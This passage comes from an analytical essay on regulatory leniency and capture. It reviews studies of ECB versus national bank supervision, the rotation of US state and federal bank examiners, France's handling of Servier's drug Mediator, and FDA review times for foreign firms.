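The ECB might have been stricter because it was new and wanted to prove itself, rather than because it was farther from the banks. Comparing teams with different makeups helps separate these explanations, since all the teams worked for the same new supervisor.

Haselmann and colleagues compared German banks that the ECB placed in the same category of size and risk. Some had subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area, so their supervisory teams included foreign supervisors and a smaller share of Germans. Risk weights rose by 2.2 points more at these banks than at the others, and reported default probabilities rose by 1 percent more. Losses did not differ between the two groups.

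This supports the idea that domestic supervisors are more lenient, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result. The share of domestic supervisors differed by only about 3 percent between the two groups, which seems too little to raise risk weights by 2.2 points when the whole transfer raised them by 7.1. Perhaps a foreign deputy had more influence than this difference reflects, or perhaps banks with subsidiaries in the euro area differed in some other way. A note to the results also defines the group with the larger increase as the banks with subsidiaries outside the euro area, which would reverse the finding. The note is probably a mistake, since the rest of the paper consistently describes the opposite. The study is still a working paper, dated November 2022, and no later version seems to have appeared.

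The ECB's staff shortage allows two more comparisons. When Haselmann and colleagues left out the smaller transferred banks, whose teams were almost entirely German, the estimated rise in risk weights increased from 7.1 to 8.4 points. Across the euro area, where they had only balance sheets, banks whose teams had many ECB and foreign staff increased their risk-weighted assets, as a share of total assets, by 3.2 points more than banks with mostly national teams. In both cases the banks with more ECB staff were also larger, so size could explain part of the difference, although all three comparisons found an effect in the same direction.

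### Less informative models

A distant supervisor may be less biased but also know less. To test this, Haselmann and colleagues examined how well the banks' models ranked borrowers by default risk. A good model assigns the highest default probabilities to the companies that later default. The accuracy ratio measures this on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
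| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks that stayed with national supervisors | 0.518 | 0.585 |
| Larger banks that moved to the ECB | 0.634 | 0.614 |

The models used by banks under national supervision improved, while those used by the larger banks transferred to European supervision got slightly worse. The decline was among safer loans, and for riskier loans the models improved in both groups.

Haselmann and colleagues conclude that national supervisors had better information. They also found that default probabilities at the larger transferred banks became 6 percent less spread out relative to the other banks, and argue that a supervisor who knows less will accept similar estimates for different borrowers. Another explanation is that the ECB distrusted very low estimates and made banks raise them, which fits well with the change being concentrated among low default probabilities. Some information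 would still be lost, because companies that used to have different estimates would now have nearly the same one, but the ECB could have done this out of caution even if it knew as much as the national supervisors.

The loss in accuracy was also small, and the researchers give no margin of error for the accuracy ratios. The larger transferred banks still had the better models at the end. The loss is more worrying when compared with the improvement those banks might have made under national supervision, but their models were already better, so they may have had less room to improve.

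*Subordinates in Charge* (Dessein, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to take the information problem seriously. It studies a reform that gave lower-level supervisors authority over some bank branches, which then became 57 to 80 percent more likely to face an intervention. Closer supervisors can therefore be stricter, perhaps because they see more and no longer have to persuade a superior. But a lower office of one supervisor is different from a national authority with its own government and industry, and more interventions do not prove that the closer officials were unbiased.

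### Where the risky loans went

Higher risk weights make loans more expensive for a bank, so it has a reason to lend less. Haselmann and colleagues found that the transferred banks cut lending to a given company by about 10 percent relative to the banks that stayed with national supervisors. For the riskiest quarter of companies, the relative cut was about 15 percentage points larger than for other companies. It was larger still for new loans, which a bank can refuse more easily than it can end existing ones.

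Bonds are easier to sell than loans, and the estimates imply that the transferred banks' holdings of corporate bonds rated below investment grade fell by about two-thirds, compared with their holdings of safer bonds and with the changes at other banks.

Much of the risk stayed in the banking system. Total lending by the transferred banks fell only slightly, while banks under national supervision expanded quickly. The share of risky companies' loans held by smaller banks rose by around 6 percent. Haselmann and colleagues warn that, over time, the stricter supervisor will oversee the safer business while the more lenient supervisors oversee the riskier business.

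The shift to smaller banks could be an improvement, because small banks are easier to close and several of them are unlikely to do as much damage as one very large bank. But smaller banks may be worse at managing risk, and the study does not show which matters more. Either way, central supervision of large firms does not eliminate the activity it discourages if firms below the size threshold can take that activity over.

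Among companies that could not easily switch banks, those that had borrowed only from transferred banks ended up with 8 to 10 percent less debt than those that had borrowed only from other banks. Their sales were 4 to 5 percent lower, and they employed about 2 percent fewer people. A national supervisor would therefore have had reason to fear that strictness would reduce employment, though fewer loans to weak companies may also prevent larger losses later.

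Banks can also respond to central supervision by changing their structure. In *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision*, Calzolari, Colliard and Loranth use a theoretical model to show that a central supervisor would monitor international banks more closely, because national supervisors fail to coordinate. But central supervision would also encourage those banks to expand abroad through branches rather than subsidiaries, which puts more pressure on the home country's deposit insurance. Under it, some banks would not expand abroad at all.

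### Do other countries show the same pattern?

Altavilla and colleagues examined whether transferred banks became less willing to lend to companies more than 90 days behind on their payments. They used loan records from 15 European countries, collected twice a year from 2012 to 2017, and did not look at risk weights. Three of the four researchers worked at the ECB, the institution they were studying.

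The transfer reduced credit to companies behind on all of their loans by 43 percent in Italy, Portugal and Spain, which the debt crisis had hit hard, and by 36 percent in a group of less affected countries that included Germany. When Altavilla and colleagues compared only companies that borrowed from several banks, as the German study did, the effect remained in the crisis countries but disappeared in the less affected group.

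Two checks make it more likely that the transfer caused the change. In the crisis countries, the change began in the second half of 2014, when the ECB took over, rather than in 2013, when the banks learned they would be transferred. In the Czech Republic and Romania, which were outside the new system, the banks that would have qualified for central supervision did not change their behavior.

The two studies disagree about how the transfer affected lending. In Germany, transferred banks reduced lending to companies in general, but Altavilla and colleagues found that transferred banks increased lending to companies with no overdue loans, by 11 percent in the crisis countries and by up to 15 percent in the others. Altavilla and colleagues also found no sign that banks under national supervision replaced the credit that risky companies lost.

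Part of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of risk. A company with a high estimated probability of default may still be paying on time, and a small bank might lend to it, but few banks want to lend to a company that has already stopped paying. Germany also has an unusually large number of small banks. Only 67 percent of its bank assets came under ECB supervision, compared with 92 percent in France, so German companies had more alternatives.

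The studies also disagree about motives. Altavilla and colleagues found the strongest effects at banks with more than €300 billion in assets and in countries with weaker public institutions. The largest bank in each country did not react more than other banks. They argue that if capture were the explanation, the biggest bank in a small country should have had the most protection and so changed the most. They think it more likely that national supervisors had paid too little attention to the damage a giant bank could do abroad.

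The later version of their study, *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (2024), which adds Martina Jasova as an author, offers two further explanations. One is the national supervisors' ability and resources, measured by their education, training and number per bank. The other is whether the borrowers were in industries that employed many people. Neither explanation requires capture, and both are close to those that Agarwal and colleagues favored for American state examiners.

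Studies that use banks' overall accounts have found more mixed results. *Restoring Confidence in Systemically Important Banks*, by Raunig and Sigmund, covers 16 euro-area countries from 2005 to 2019. In two of its three statistical models, the transferred banks' average risk weight fell by about 3 points relative to other banks. In the third, which lets each bank follow its own trend, it barely changed.

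This looks like the opposite of the German result, but both can be true. Suppose half of a bank's loans have a risk weight of 30 percent and half have 70 percent, so the average is 50. A stricter supervisor adds 7 points to every loan, which raises the average to 57. If the bank then replaces half of its risky loans with safe ones, the average becomes

0.75 × 37 + 0.25 × 77 = 47%,

which is lower than before, although the supervisor is stricter about every loan. The German study avoids this problem by following individual borrowers, so it is the better guide to leniency. Raunig and Sigmund also found that the transferred banks became more profitable relative to others, which suggests that closer supervision did not do them much harm.

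Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer (2026), in *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers*, studied banks' financial accounts from 2010 to 2021. Banks supervised by the ECB took less risk, and their lending grew more slowly but more steadily. The steadying effect was strongest where national supervision had been weakest. Smaller banks expanded their lending faster in countries where the ECB supervised a larger share of bank assets. The researchers see this as a benefit of a safer banking system, but small banks may also have been picking up customers that large ones had turned away. Their data do not show how risky the new loans were.

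Overall, the studies since 2019 support the claim that transferred banks became more cautious. They give less support to the German finding that risk moved to smaller banks, and hardly any to the idea that regulatory capture is the general explanation.

### Local leniency without evidence of home bias

The German results are the clearest evidence so far of local leniency, because the supervisors applied the same rules to loans to the same companies. However, Haselmann and colleagues compared large German banks with small German banks, so the results do not show home bias. A test for home bias would need to compare how BaFin and the Bundesbank treated German and foreign-owned banks of similar size that lent to the same companies.

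National supervisors may well have wanted their largest banks to compete well with foreign banks, and lower capital requirements would have helped. But the same leniency gave those banks an advantage over smaller German rivals, and the study does not show which effect, if either, the supervisors intended.

The ECB itself does not seem to have favored some countries over others. Haselmann and colleagues found no significant difference between how it treated banks in Cyprus, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain and how it treated banks elsewhere in the euro area. This evidence is modest because the comparison used balance sheets rather than individual loans. Equal treatment is also not necessarily right if banks in some countries held riskier loans than their accounts suggested.

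## State and federal examiners of the same American banks

Each large German bank moved to the ECB only once, so researchers had to compare it with banks that remained under national supervision. Thousands of American banks alternate between a nearby state examiner and a more distant federal one every year or so. Home bias cannot explain why one examiner is softer than the other, because the examiners and the banks are all American. Local leniency can explain it, but state and federal agencies also differ in other ways. For example, most states charge banks for examinations, while the two federal agencies involved do not.

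### How the examiners take turns

A bank with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and to one federal agency. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, supervises the state banks that have joined it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises the others. Between 1996 and 2010, state-chartered banks made up about 80 percent of American commercial banks but held 38 percent of the assets.

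Federal law requires an on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months. To spare state banks two sets of examiners in the same year, Congress called in the Riegle Act of 1994 for guidelines on when a state examination could replace a federal one. State and federal examiners now alternate every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The asset limit for the longer cycle is $3 billion in the current U.S. Code, up from $500 million in 2007.

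The law permits this rotation but does not require it. In the FDIC's published text, state examinations "may" fill alternate periods if the federal agency accepts them. The agencies set the actual schedule by agreement, so a federal agency could in principle examine a troubling bank out of turn. This seems to have been uncommon. Agarwal and colleagues found that most turns lasted between four and eight quarters, and that the exceptions came mainly from bank mergers and staffing problems.

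Examiners read the bank's documents, go through its loans and meet its managers. Then they grade its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, whose initials give the CAMELS rating its name. The bank also gets an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5. A bank with a 4 or 5 goes on the FDIC's list of problem banks. The overall grade affects what a bank pays for deposit insurance, whether it can merge with another bank and whether the Fed will lend to it. The rotation includes only banks that looked fairly healthy, with a 1 or 2 at their last examination.

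### Why a fixed rotation helps

Suppose two banks in the same town have opposite schedules:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Federal average minus state average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank A | State: 1 | Federal: 2 | State: 2 | Federal: 2 | 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 |
| Bank B | Federal: 1 | State: 2 | Federal: 2 | State: 2 | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 |

Federal examiners look half a grade stricter in Bank A's four examinations, but this may be because the town's factory closed in year 2 and borrowers fell behind on their loans. The closure also hurt Bank B, where it makes federal examiners look half a grade more lenient. The two gaps average to zero, which is correct if both sets of examiners are equally strict. If federal examiners were stricter, a positive gap would remain after averaging over many banks.

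As in the restaurant example, this comparison works because a fixed calendar sets which examiner's turn it is, regardless of the bank's choice or health. At the start of 1996, about 2,200 of the banks in the study were under a federal examiner and about 2,500 were under a state one, and the two groups were similar in most respects. A bank can escape the rotation by switching to a national charter, but Agarwal and colleagues found that few did, and that the switches were unrelated to whose turn it was.

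### Federal examiners gave worse grades

Agarwal and colleagues published their study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014. The April 2013 version covers about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. On average, federal examiners gave the same bank a grade 0.095 points worse than state examiners did, roughly as if they had graded one bank in ten a full point worse and agreed with the states about the rest. Because grades seldom change, this gap is about a third of the typical variation in a single bank's grade over time. The gap was almost the same for the Fed and the FDIC, and it shrank only slightly, to 0.081, when the researchers adjusted for the bank's size, profits and capital.

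Federal examiners were stricter on all six components. The gap was largest for management, at 0.119 points, and smallest for liquidity, at 0.057. Judging managers leaves more room for discretion than measuring how much cash a bank can raise, so we would expect this pattern if the examiners differed in attitude.

Federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades and state examiners 38 percent. Agarwal and colleagues say federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often, though the ratio is closer to 1.6. The ratio was 2.2 for downgrades to a grade of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The average bank's grade worsened by about 0.07 points at its first federal examination and improved by about 0.05 at the state examination that followed.

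The evidence for this reversal is less stable than the evidence on downgrades, as the January 2012 draft by Agarwal and colleagues shows:

| Share of changes that federal examiners made | January 2012 draft | April 2013 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downgrades of Fed-supervised banks | 76% | 73% |
| Downgrades of FDIC-supervised banks | 65% | 60% |
| Upgrades of Fed-supervised banks | 43% | 35% |
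| Upgrades of FDIC-supervised banks | 58% | 46% |

In the draft, the FDIC upgraded banks more often than the states did, and a federal downgrade did not predict a state upgrade at the next examination. The sample and method changed between the two versions. The finding that federal examiners downgraded more is therefore safer to rely on than the claim that state examiners undid those downgrades.

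Banks reported about 3 percent more bad loans, slightly lower profits and slightly more capital during federal examiners' turns than during state examiners' turns, but their lending grew just as fast. Some of these changes began in the six months before the federal examiners arrived, so the true differences are probably larger than the measured ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also studied what happened when the rotation began. State banks had previously had federal oversight every year, but now a federal examiner led only every other examination. They compared these banks with similar national banks and savings institutions, whose supervision had not changed much. The state banks' grades improved by 0.081 points relative to the others, and they reported fewer bad loans. This suggests that a strict regulator loses some influence when it shares the work with a lenient one. This inference depends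 on the plausible assumption that the stricter examiner's view had prevailed when both were involved.

### Did the leniency do harm?

A lower grade could mean that federal examiners were too harsh, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks. Banks failed more often in states where examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones. States with a failure rate one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between states) had a gap between state and federal grades that was about 40 percent wider. The FDIC also sold failed banks' assets at larger discounts in more lenient states, which may be a sign that regulators had acted too late.

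These are correlations between states, and the rotation does not show that they are causal. A local recession could cause bank failures and also make state examiners reluctant to crack down, even if their reluctance caused none of the failures. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causation here.

Their evidence on individual banks is somewhat better. Banks that federal examiners had graded more harshly than state examiners had were more likely to become problem banks later. A gap one standard deviation wider raised the likelihood by 40 percent, even after the researchers adjusted for the bank's past grades and for how much the examiners disagreed in either direction. But a problem bank is one that examiners have graded 4 or 5, so this partly shows that harsh grades predict more harsh grades. The German study's check was firmer because it used the banks' actual loan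 losses.

### Why state examiners were softer

Agarwal and colleagues considered three explanations: state examiners care more about the local economy, they lack resources, or they serve the banks' interests or their own. The researchers tested these explanations by looking at where and when the gap was widest.

Concern for the local economy fits the evidence best. The gap was around 50 percent wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and about 20 percent wider when house price growth was one standard deviation lower. The 2012 draft also found a gap of 0.042 points in 2000–2006 and 0.113 in 2007–2009, during the financial crisis. State examiners may have held back to protect local jobs and lending. But the gap could have widened even if they cared no more about local jobs than before, because a recession creates more doubtful cases for examiners to disagree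 about, and federal examiners may have become harsher under public scrutiny.

The evidence that resources mattered is weaker. Examiners were less lenient in states that spent more of their budgets on training and in states with more experienced staff, but both results were only marginally significant. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget relative to bank assets made no detectable difference. This suggests that examiners' skill mattered more than their number.

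The researchers tested for corruption using convictions of public officials, a ranking of states' integrity laws and a score for the quality of state institutions. None of these predicted leniency. State and local government spending per person did, at least as strongly as unemployment did. The researchers had included spending as a possible sign of poor government, but it could reflect many other things, and they did not treat it as evidence of capture.

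Agarwal and colleagues also looked for a revolving door by collecting examiners' résumés from a networking website. Examiners were stricter in states where more of them later took jobs in finance, and the researchers infer that these examiners were more skilled. This counts against the idea that examiners go easy on banks to get hired, although the measure misses anyone who hoped for such a job and never got one. None of the tests would detect examiners who had come to share the bankers' outlook.

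### What changed after the 2012 draft

The draft's argument for capture relied mostly on fees. State banking departments typically charge banks in proportion to their assets, so a department loses a lot of fee revenue when a large bank switches to another charter. Consistent with this, state examiners were more lenient toward large banks. The draft also reported that states with more experienced examiners, and more examiners per bank, were more lenient, perhaps because those examiners had grown close to the banks or had better prospects of working for them.

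The 2013 version kept the result for large banks but no longer treated it as evidence for capture specifically. Large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so all three explanations predict the same pattern. The result for experienced examiners reversed, and the one for examiners per bank disappeared. The researchers had also changed their sample and how they compared states, so it is hard to know which version to trust on this point. The evidence against capture is therefore not much stronger than the earlier evidence for it. The published article kept the 2013 explanation.

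The 2013 version also found that states with more new banks, including banks that had moved there, had more lenient examiners, so the fee explanation may still be partly right. State banking departments often advertise how accessible they are, and banks may choose states partly for that reason. A department that depends on fees would benefit from those choices, whether or not anyone intended it.

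### The state supervisors' reply

The draft angered state officials. Their professional association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), wrote in March 2012 that the researchers had not consulted any state regulator and did not understand how examinations work (CSBS 2012). *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, by Rehm, reports that California's banking commissioner, Bill Haraf, also complained that two of the four researchers worked for the Fed. Amit Seru, one of the other two, replied that the study needed collaborators with access to the confidential grades, and that the Fed had not influenced the paper. CSBS could not check the calculations itself because the grades are confidential.

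CSBS's main objection was that state and federal examiners do not work independently. They share information throughout, and in a joint examination the lead agency manages the work but both sides agree on the grade. Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, made much the same point to Rehm, and as a federal official she had less reason to defend the states. But this cooperation should make the grades more alike. If the two sides always agreed on them, it would not matter who led the examination, and the study found that it did matter. The results also held when the researchers excluded the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which usually have joint examinations.

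CSBS also corrected the draft's statement that grades do not change between examinations, and the 2013 version says that they rarely change. During the crisis, regulators often lowered grades without a visit, based on banks' financial reports. Some of these downgrades may have distorted the results for the crisis years, but they are unlikely to explain the gap before the crisis, which was smaller and still statistically clear.

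Haraf argued that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between a state examination and a federal one. CSBS added that a downgrade does not prove the previous grade was wrong. Both points are true of any single bank, but they do not easily explain a pattern that follows the rotation between state and federal examiners. Seru told Rehm that there is no obvious reason why, for 15 years, banks would keep getting worse just before the federal examiners' turn.

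The study's evidence is weaker against the objection that the harsher grade may not be the right one. CSBS argued that state examiners know local conditions and can balance the federal agencies' national view. The rotation cannot show which grade is right, and the evidence on what later happened to the banks is only suggestive. CSBS also had good grounds for its objection about capture, since Seru conceded to Rehm that he had no conclusive evidence that state examiners were protecting their budgets.

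CSBS also pointed out that federal regulators had been lenient with the largest banks, none of which they ever classed as a problem bank. In November 2008 Citigroup's national banks were running out of funding, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was close to having to shut them. Yet it had given Citigroup a 3 for liquidity. When the FDIC's chairman questioned this, the head of the OCC explained that the OCC had taken into account the rescue they were about to approve. The rotation does not cover national banks, and Agarwal and colleagues' estimate for the OCC in their wider sample was too imprecise to show whether it was stricter than the states. Federal examiners' strictness with small banks is therefore a poor guide to how they would treat a very large one.

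## National drug approvals and domestic manufacturers

A drug agency decides whether a company may sell a drug, and it can stop sales later if the drug proves dangerous. France's medicines agency let the French company Servier sell a pill called Mediator until November 2009, although Italian officials had raised concerns about it in 1998 and sales in Spain and Italy had ended by 2004. This looks like a regulator protecting a domestic firm. The case is well documented because two official inquiries and a criminal court examined it. The other evidence on drug approval is statistical and much weaker, because most of it does not show how regulators treated comparable firms.

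### An appetite suppressant under another name

Servier began selling Mediator in France in 1976 for use alongside a diet in patients with high blood fats, or with diabetes and excess weight. Its main effect was to suppress appetite. The body converts Mediator into norfenfluramine, as it does Ponderal and Isoméride, two slimming drugs that Servier also sold. Bensadon, Marie and Morelle (2011), of France's social affairs inspectorate, investigated for six weeks and interviewed about 100 people. They report in *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR* that the recommended doses of all three drugs led to about the same level of norfenfluramine in the blood.

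In 1995 an international study linked appetite suppressants to pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare and deadly disease of the blood vessels in the lungs. The French agency restricted Ponderal and Isoméride but left Mediator alone because it did not regard Mediator as an appetite suppressant. The health ministry did, and in the same year it banned pharmacists from using benfluorex, Mediator's active ingredient, in preparations they mixed themselves. France suspended Ponderal and Isoméride in 1997, but Mediator stayed on the market for another 12 years.

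The agency also had reason to doubt that Mediator worked. French reviewers rejected its use for diabetes in 1987, but nobody put the decision into effect. The agency removed diabetes from the authorization in April 1997, then reversed itself in June. Bensadon and colleagues found the reversal incomprehensible and concluded that only a senior official in drug evaluation could have ordered it. The reversal comes close to forbearance, since the agency had judged the evidence for diabetes inadequate and allowed the use anyway.

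According to the national health insurer, 82 percent of the women and 67 percent of the men who took Mediator in 2008 took it for an unapproved use. Servier disputes such figures and maintains that off-label prescribing was modest.

### The European review

In 1998 Italy's medicines agency asked for a European discussion of Mediator, and a group of national safety experts took it up that September. France and Italy led the review and Spain joined later, according to a French Senate inquiry. A first report in May 1999 found no certain evidence that the drug damaged the heart or nerves in humans, but recommended more studies. A revised report in October warned that patients might be getting toxic amounts of norfenfluramine, and that Mediator worked less well against diabetes than metformin, a standard drug. The experts asked Servier for a clinical study.

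Negotiations over the study's design lasted until November 2000. Servier at first wanted doctors to listen to patients' hearts instead of examining them with ultrasound. One of the Italian experts, Renato Bertini Malgarini, told the senators that he and his colleague Giuseppe Pimpinella would have asked for Mediator's suspension if the disagreement had continued. Servier accepted ultrasound, but both Italians moved to other jobs in 2001, and the company did not begin a similar study until 2006. A former head of drug evaluation at the French agency said that he had not considered the matter a priority and that the agency had no legal means to make Servier produce the study.

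The French agency remained involved when the question went to the European level. The European group consisted of national experts, so French officials helped lead the review of a French company's drug. Pimpinella recalled that France was among the countries that rated the danger lower. He also said that the director of the French regional center monitoring Mediator had assured him in 1998 that a reassessment had already been favorable to the drug.

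This is some evidence of local leniency, because experts from several countries assessed the same drug and those from France, the manufacturer's country, worried less than the Italians. But it depends on one Italian expert's memory more than ten years later, and experts from at least one other country also worried less.

Bensadon and colleagues say the review got bogged down. The Sénat thinks this is too harsh on the European experts, who had alerted authorities to the problem. It puts more of the blame on those who then failed to act, especially in France, where patients took more than 80 percent of all benfluorex.

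### Who ended sales in Spain and Italy

Sources conflict on whether Spain or Servier withdrew Mediator from the Spanish market in 2003. Prescrire's *The Mediator° scandal in France* (2011) states that Spain withdrew the drug's authorization. Prescrire is an independent French medical journal that had criticized Mediator since 1997. The Spanish agency's website also referred to a withdrawal and gave a possible link to heart valve disease as the reason. Pharmafile's *Servier's Mediator provokes French drug safety controversy* (2011) says Servier withdrew the drug voluntarily, in Spain in 2003 and in Italy in 2004.

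Neither Spain nor Italy banned Mediator. Its authorizations in both countries expired unless the company renewed them, and the Sénat found that Servier did not apply for renewal. Servier says the same, as did the acting director of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates drug regulation in the EU.

Servier's motive is less certain. One of its executives, Lucy Vincent, told The Lancet (2011) that the company was selling very little in those countries. But Spanish doctors had published a case of heart valve disease in a patient on Mediator in February 2003, and the Spanish agency reported it to the EMA that October. Irène Frachon, a French lung specialist whose research later helped end sales in France, suspects Servier left before a ban could endanger its authorizations elsewhere. An adviser to the head of the French agency thought the valve case had made a commercial withdrawal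 easier. Both motives may have played a part, since a company has little reason to defend a drug in a small market if doing so could endanger its sales in a large one.

No government had ordered the withdrawal. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the EMA's acting director, Andreas Pott, argued that EU rules called for an alert after a member state withdrew or suspended a drug, and that none had. A former official of the French agency told the senators that Servier had not informed the agency either. A company that quietly leaves a market can thus keep other regulators from getting the warning that a ban would have triggered.

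In January 2006 the French Court of Auditors criticized the country's drug agency for staying silent when Mediator left the Spanish market, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. In April the agency's director wrongly stated in a signed reply that Mediator was no longer on sale in France.

### Ten years of French warnings

In February 1999 Georges Chiche, a cardiologist in Marseille, reported the first French case of heart valve disease in a patient taking Mediator. A report of pulmonary arterial hypertension followed in June. Bensadon and colleagues concluded that the agency should have withdrawn the drug that year, given these cases, the European discussion and what was already known about Ponderal and Isoméride. Instead, the agency's safety unit reclassified the link in Chiche's case as doubtful without asking for the full medical file.

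Servier pointed out that the patient had once had a massive heart attack, but Chiche showed the senators scans taken after it in which the valve did not leak. He also questioned how a Servier representative and one of his own former professors had learned of his report. The national drug safety commission never acknowledged receiving the report, which discouraged him from reporting other cases.

Part of the delay had a more innocent cause. Doctors report only about 5 percent of side effects, an adviser to the national health insurer told the senators. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, the authorities hear about only

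0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1 patient in 20,000.

French doctors were prescribing about 300,000 Mediator treatments a year in 1998. If only 5% of injuries were reported, 300 injuries would have produced 15 reports. The authorities received 30 reports of valve disease between 1998 and 2009. An agency that waits for reports to accumulate will therefore react slowly to any drug, domestic or foreign.

But the French agency was slow to act even on the reports it had. A technical committee discussed Mediator at 17 meetings before the national drug safety commission put it on the agenda in November 2005. In 2007 the commission asked for a new assessment, and some members already thought the risks outweighed the benefits. A separate commission for authorizations let Servier keep selling Mediator for diabetes. In Spain, by contrast, the safety committee takes over weighing a drug's benefits against its risks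 once the drug is on the market.

The decisive evidence came mostly from outside the agency. Frachon found a link to valve disease among hospital patients in Brest. The national health insurer examined the records of more than a million diabetics and found that those on Mediator were about three times as likely to go to hospital with certain heart problems. Servier's own study also found valve abnormalities. The agency suspended sales from November 30, 2009, and an EU-wide withdrawal followed in 2010.

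### Deaths and convictions

Five months after their first report, Bensadon, Marie and Morelle published a follow-up, *Rapport sur la pharmacovigilance et gouvernance de la chaîne du médicament* (2011), which cited studies that attributed between 500 and 2,000 deaths to Mediator. Scientists disputed how to estimate the number.

It is also hard to show that Mediator harmed a particular patient. By July 31, 2026, patients had brought 1,183 claims in the civil courts, according to Servier (2026). Judges or court experts had examined 993 of them and attributed the illness to Mediator in 263. Another 10,241 claims had gone to the state compensation office.

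A Paris criminal court found both Servier and the French agency guilty (Prescrire, *France's Mediator° trial reveals a cosy relationship*, 2021). It convicted Servier and its former second-in-command, Jean-Philippe Seta, of aggravated deception and of involuntary manslaughter and injury. The court fined Servier €2.7 million and gave Seta a four-year suspended prison sentence, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

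An appeals court also found Servier guilty of fraud, ordered the company to repay €415.6 million to the social security system and fined it almost €9 million, according to Reuters' *French drugmaker Servier ordered to pay $471 million for Mediator scandal*. Servier said it would appeal to France's highest court.

### Why the agency tolerated Mediator

Bensadon and colleagues mostly blamed Servier, which for 35 years had pressed everyone involved in drug regulation to keep Mediator on the market. Several witnesses told them the company had "anesthetized" the system. But Bensadon's team also asked why the agency had been so easy to influence.

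One reason was that the agency was overworked. It made about 80,000 decisions a year, followed complicated legal procedures and feared lawsuits from companies. Officials also treated withdrawing a drug as a last resort. They demanded strong scientific proof of a risk but accepted weak evidence of a benefit, so any doubt helped the manufacturer.

The agency was also close to the industry. A representative of the drug companies' association sat on its commissions, and outside experts did not always declare their ties to companies. At least two of the agency's most important officials formed financial ties with Servier after leaving. Bensadon and colleagues concluded that the agency and the industry had in effect produced expert opinions together. Prescrire concluded from the trial that officials, outside experts and the company had constantly sought consensus and so delayed Mediator's withdrawal.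 Prescrire had warned about the drug for years and may have been inclined to judge the agency harshly, but Bensadon's team of inspectors had no such history.

Vincent complained that the inspectors never let Servier present its case. They had no legal power to inspect the company, and relied on its public documents and its letters to the authorities. Vincent's objection was reasonable in 2011, but it carries less weight now that Servier has defended itself in court and lost.

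The French drug agency's handling of Servier's benfluorex was regulatory capture in the broad sense, because officials had career ties to the company, shared its outlook and depended on its information. It may also meet Carpenter and Moss's stricter standard, since Servier's efforts to influence the agency are well documented and probably account for much of the delay. Servier was convicted of deception, but French officials had more information about benfluorex than the FAA had about MCAS when Boeing misled it. The health ministry had listed benfluorex as an appetite suppressant in 1995, and the agency's own safety unit pointed out the drug's connection with Ponderal and Isoméride in 1999.

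Home bias is much harder to show. An overworked agency that feared lawsuits would probably have been slow to withdraw a Swiss drug too. The same agency restricted and then suspended Ponderal and Isoméride, which were also Servier products, so being French did not always protect the company. But a French company has more opportunities to hire French experts and befriend French officials. Frachon told The Lancet that a local politician had telephoned Chiche after his 1999 report to deny that Mediator was responsible. Vincent said concerns about Servier's lobbying power were exaggerated.

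A proper test would compare Mediator with a similar drug from a foreign company, but neither inquiry did this. Spain and Italy cannot substitute for that comparison, because they did not ban Mediator either. France also had most of the patients, which gave its agency more evidence than any other but also gave Servier the strongest reason to fight there. Bensadon and colleagues warned against generalizing from a single drug.

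### How quickly the FDA reviews foreign firms' drugs

Studies of many drugs avoid that problem, but they usually measure whether or how quickly drugs were approved, not whether the regulator was lenient. In the largest American study, Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA approved big companies' drugs faster mainly because it knew those companies better.

Early entry also helped big companies. When no treatment exists for a disease, patients and their organizations press the FDA to approve one, and the pressure eases once a drug or two is available. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987, and took longer to approve several later AIDS drugs. In the study's simpler models, the tenth drug for a disease took about two months longer to approve than the first. Familiarity and early entry together accounted for up to 70 percent of big companies' advantage.

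Political influence did not explain much about approval times. Companies that spent more on lobbying got faster approvals, but they had also submitted more drugs, and the effect of lobbying disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the number of submissions. They used several methods to separate the effect of lobbying from its causes, and only one still showed faster approvals in the fullest models. The test was rough because the lobbying figures date from 1997 and 1998, while the drugs go back to 1979. Older companies waited longer than younger ones, even though they should have had more time to build relationships with the agency.

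The result for foreign companies is less solid than the average advantage of two months makes it look. The models that compare foreign and American companies use only 410 to 427 of the study's 766 drugs, because information about many companies was missing. The models estimate a coefficient that works as a multiplier on review time. A coefficient of −0.234, for example, multiplies it by

e^(−0.234) = 0.79,

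which means that the review is 21 percent shorter. The estimate shrinks as the researchers adjust for more differences between drugs and companies:

| The model adjusts for | Reviews of foreign companies' drugs | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company size, experience and mergers, rare diseases, order of entry | 21% shorter | Yes |
| The same, plus type of disease | 18% shorter | Yes |
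| The same, plus the company's age | 14% shorter | No |
| The same, plus party politics and FDA staffing | 9% shorter | No |

Carpenter and colleagues found no sign that the FDA reviewed American companies' drugs faster, even though foreign companies cannot contribute directly to American election campaigns. They conclude that domestic companies do "much worse" than foreign ones, but that is stronger than these figures justify.

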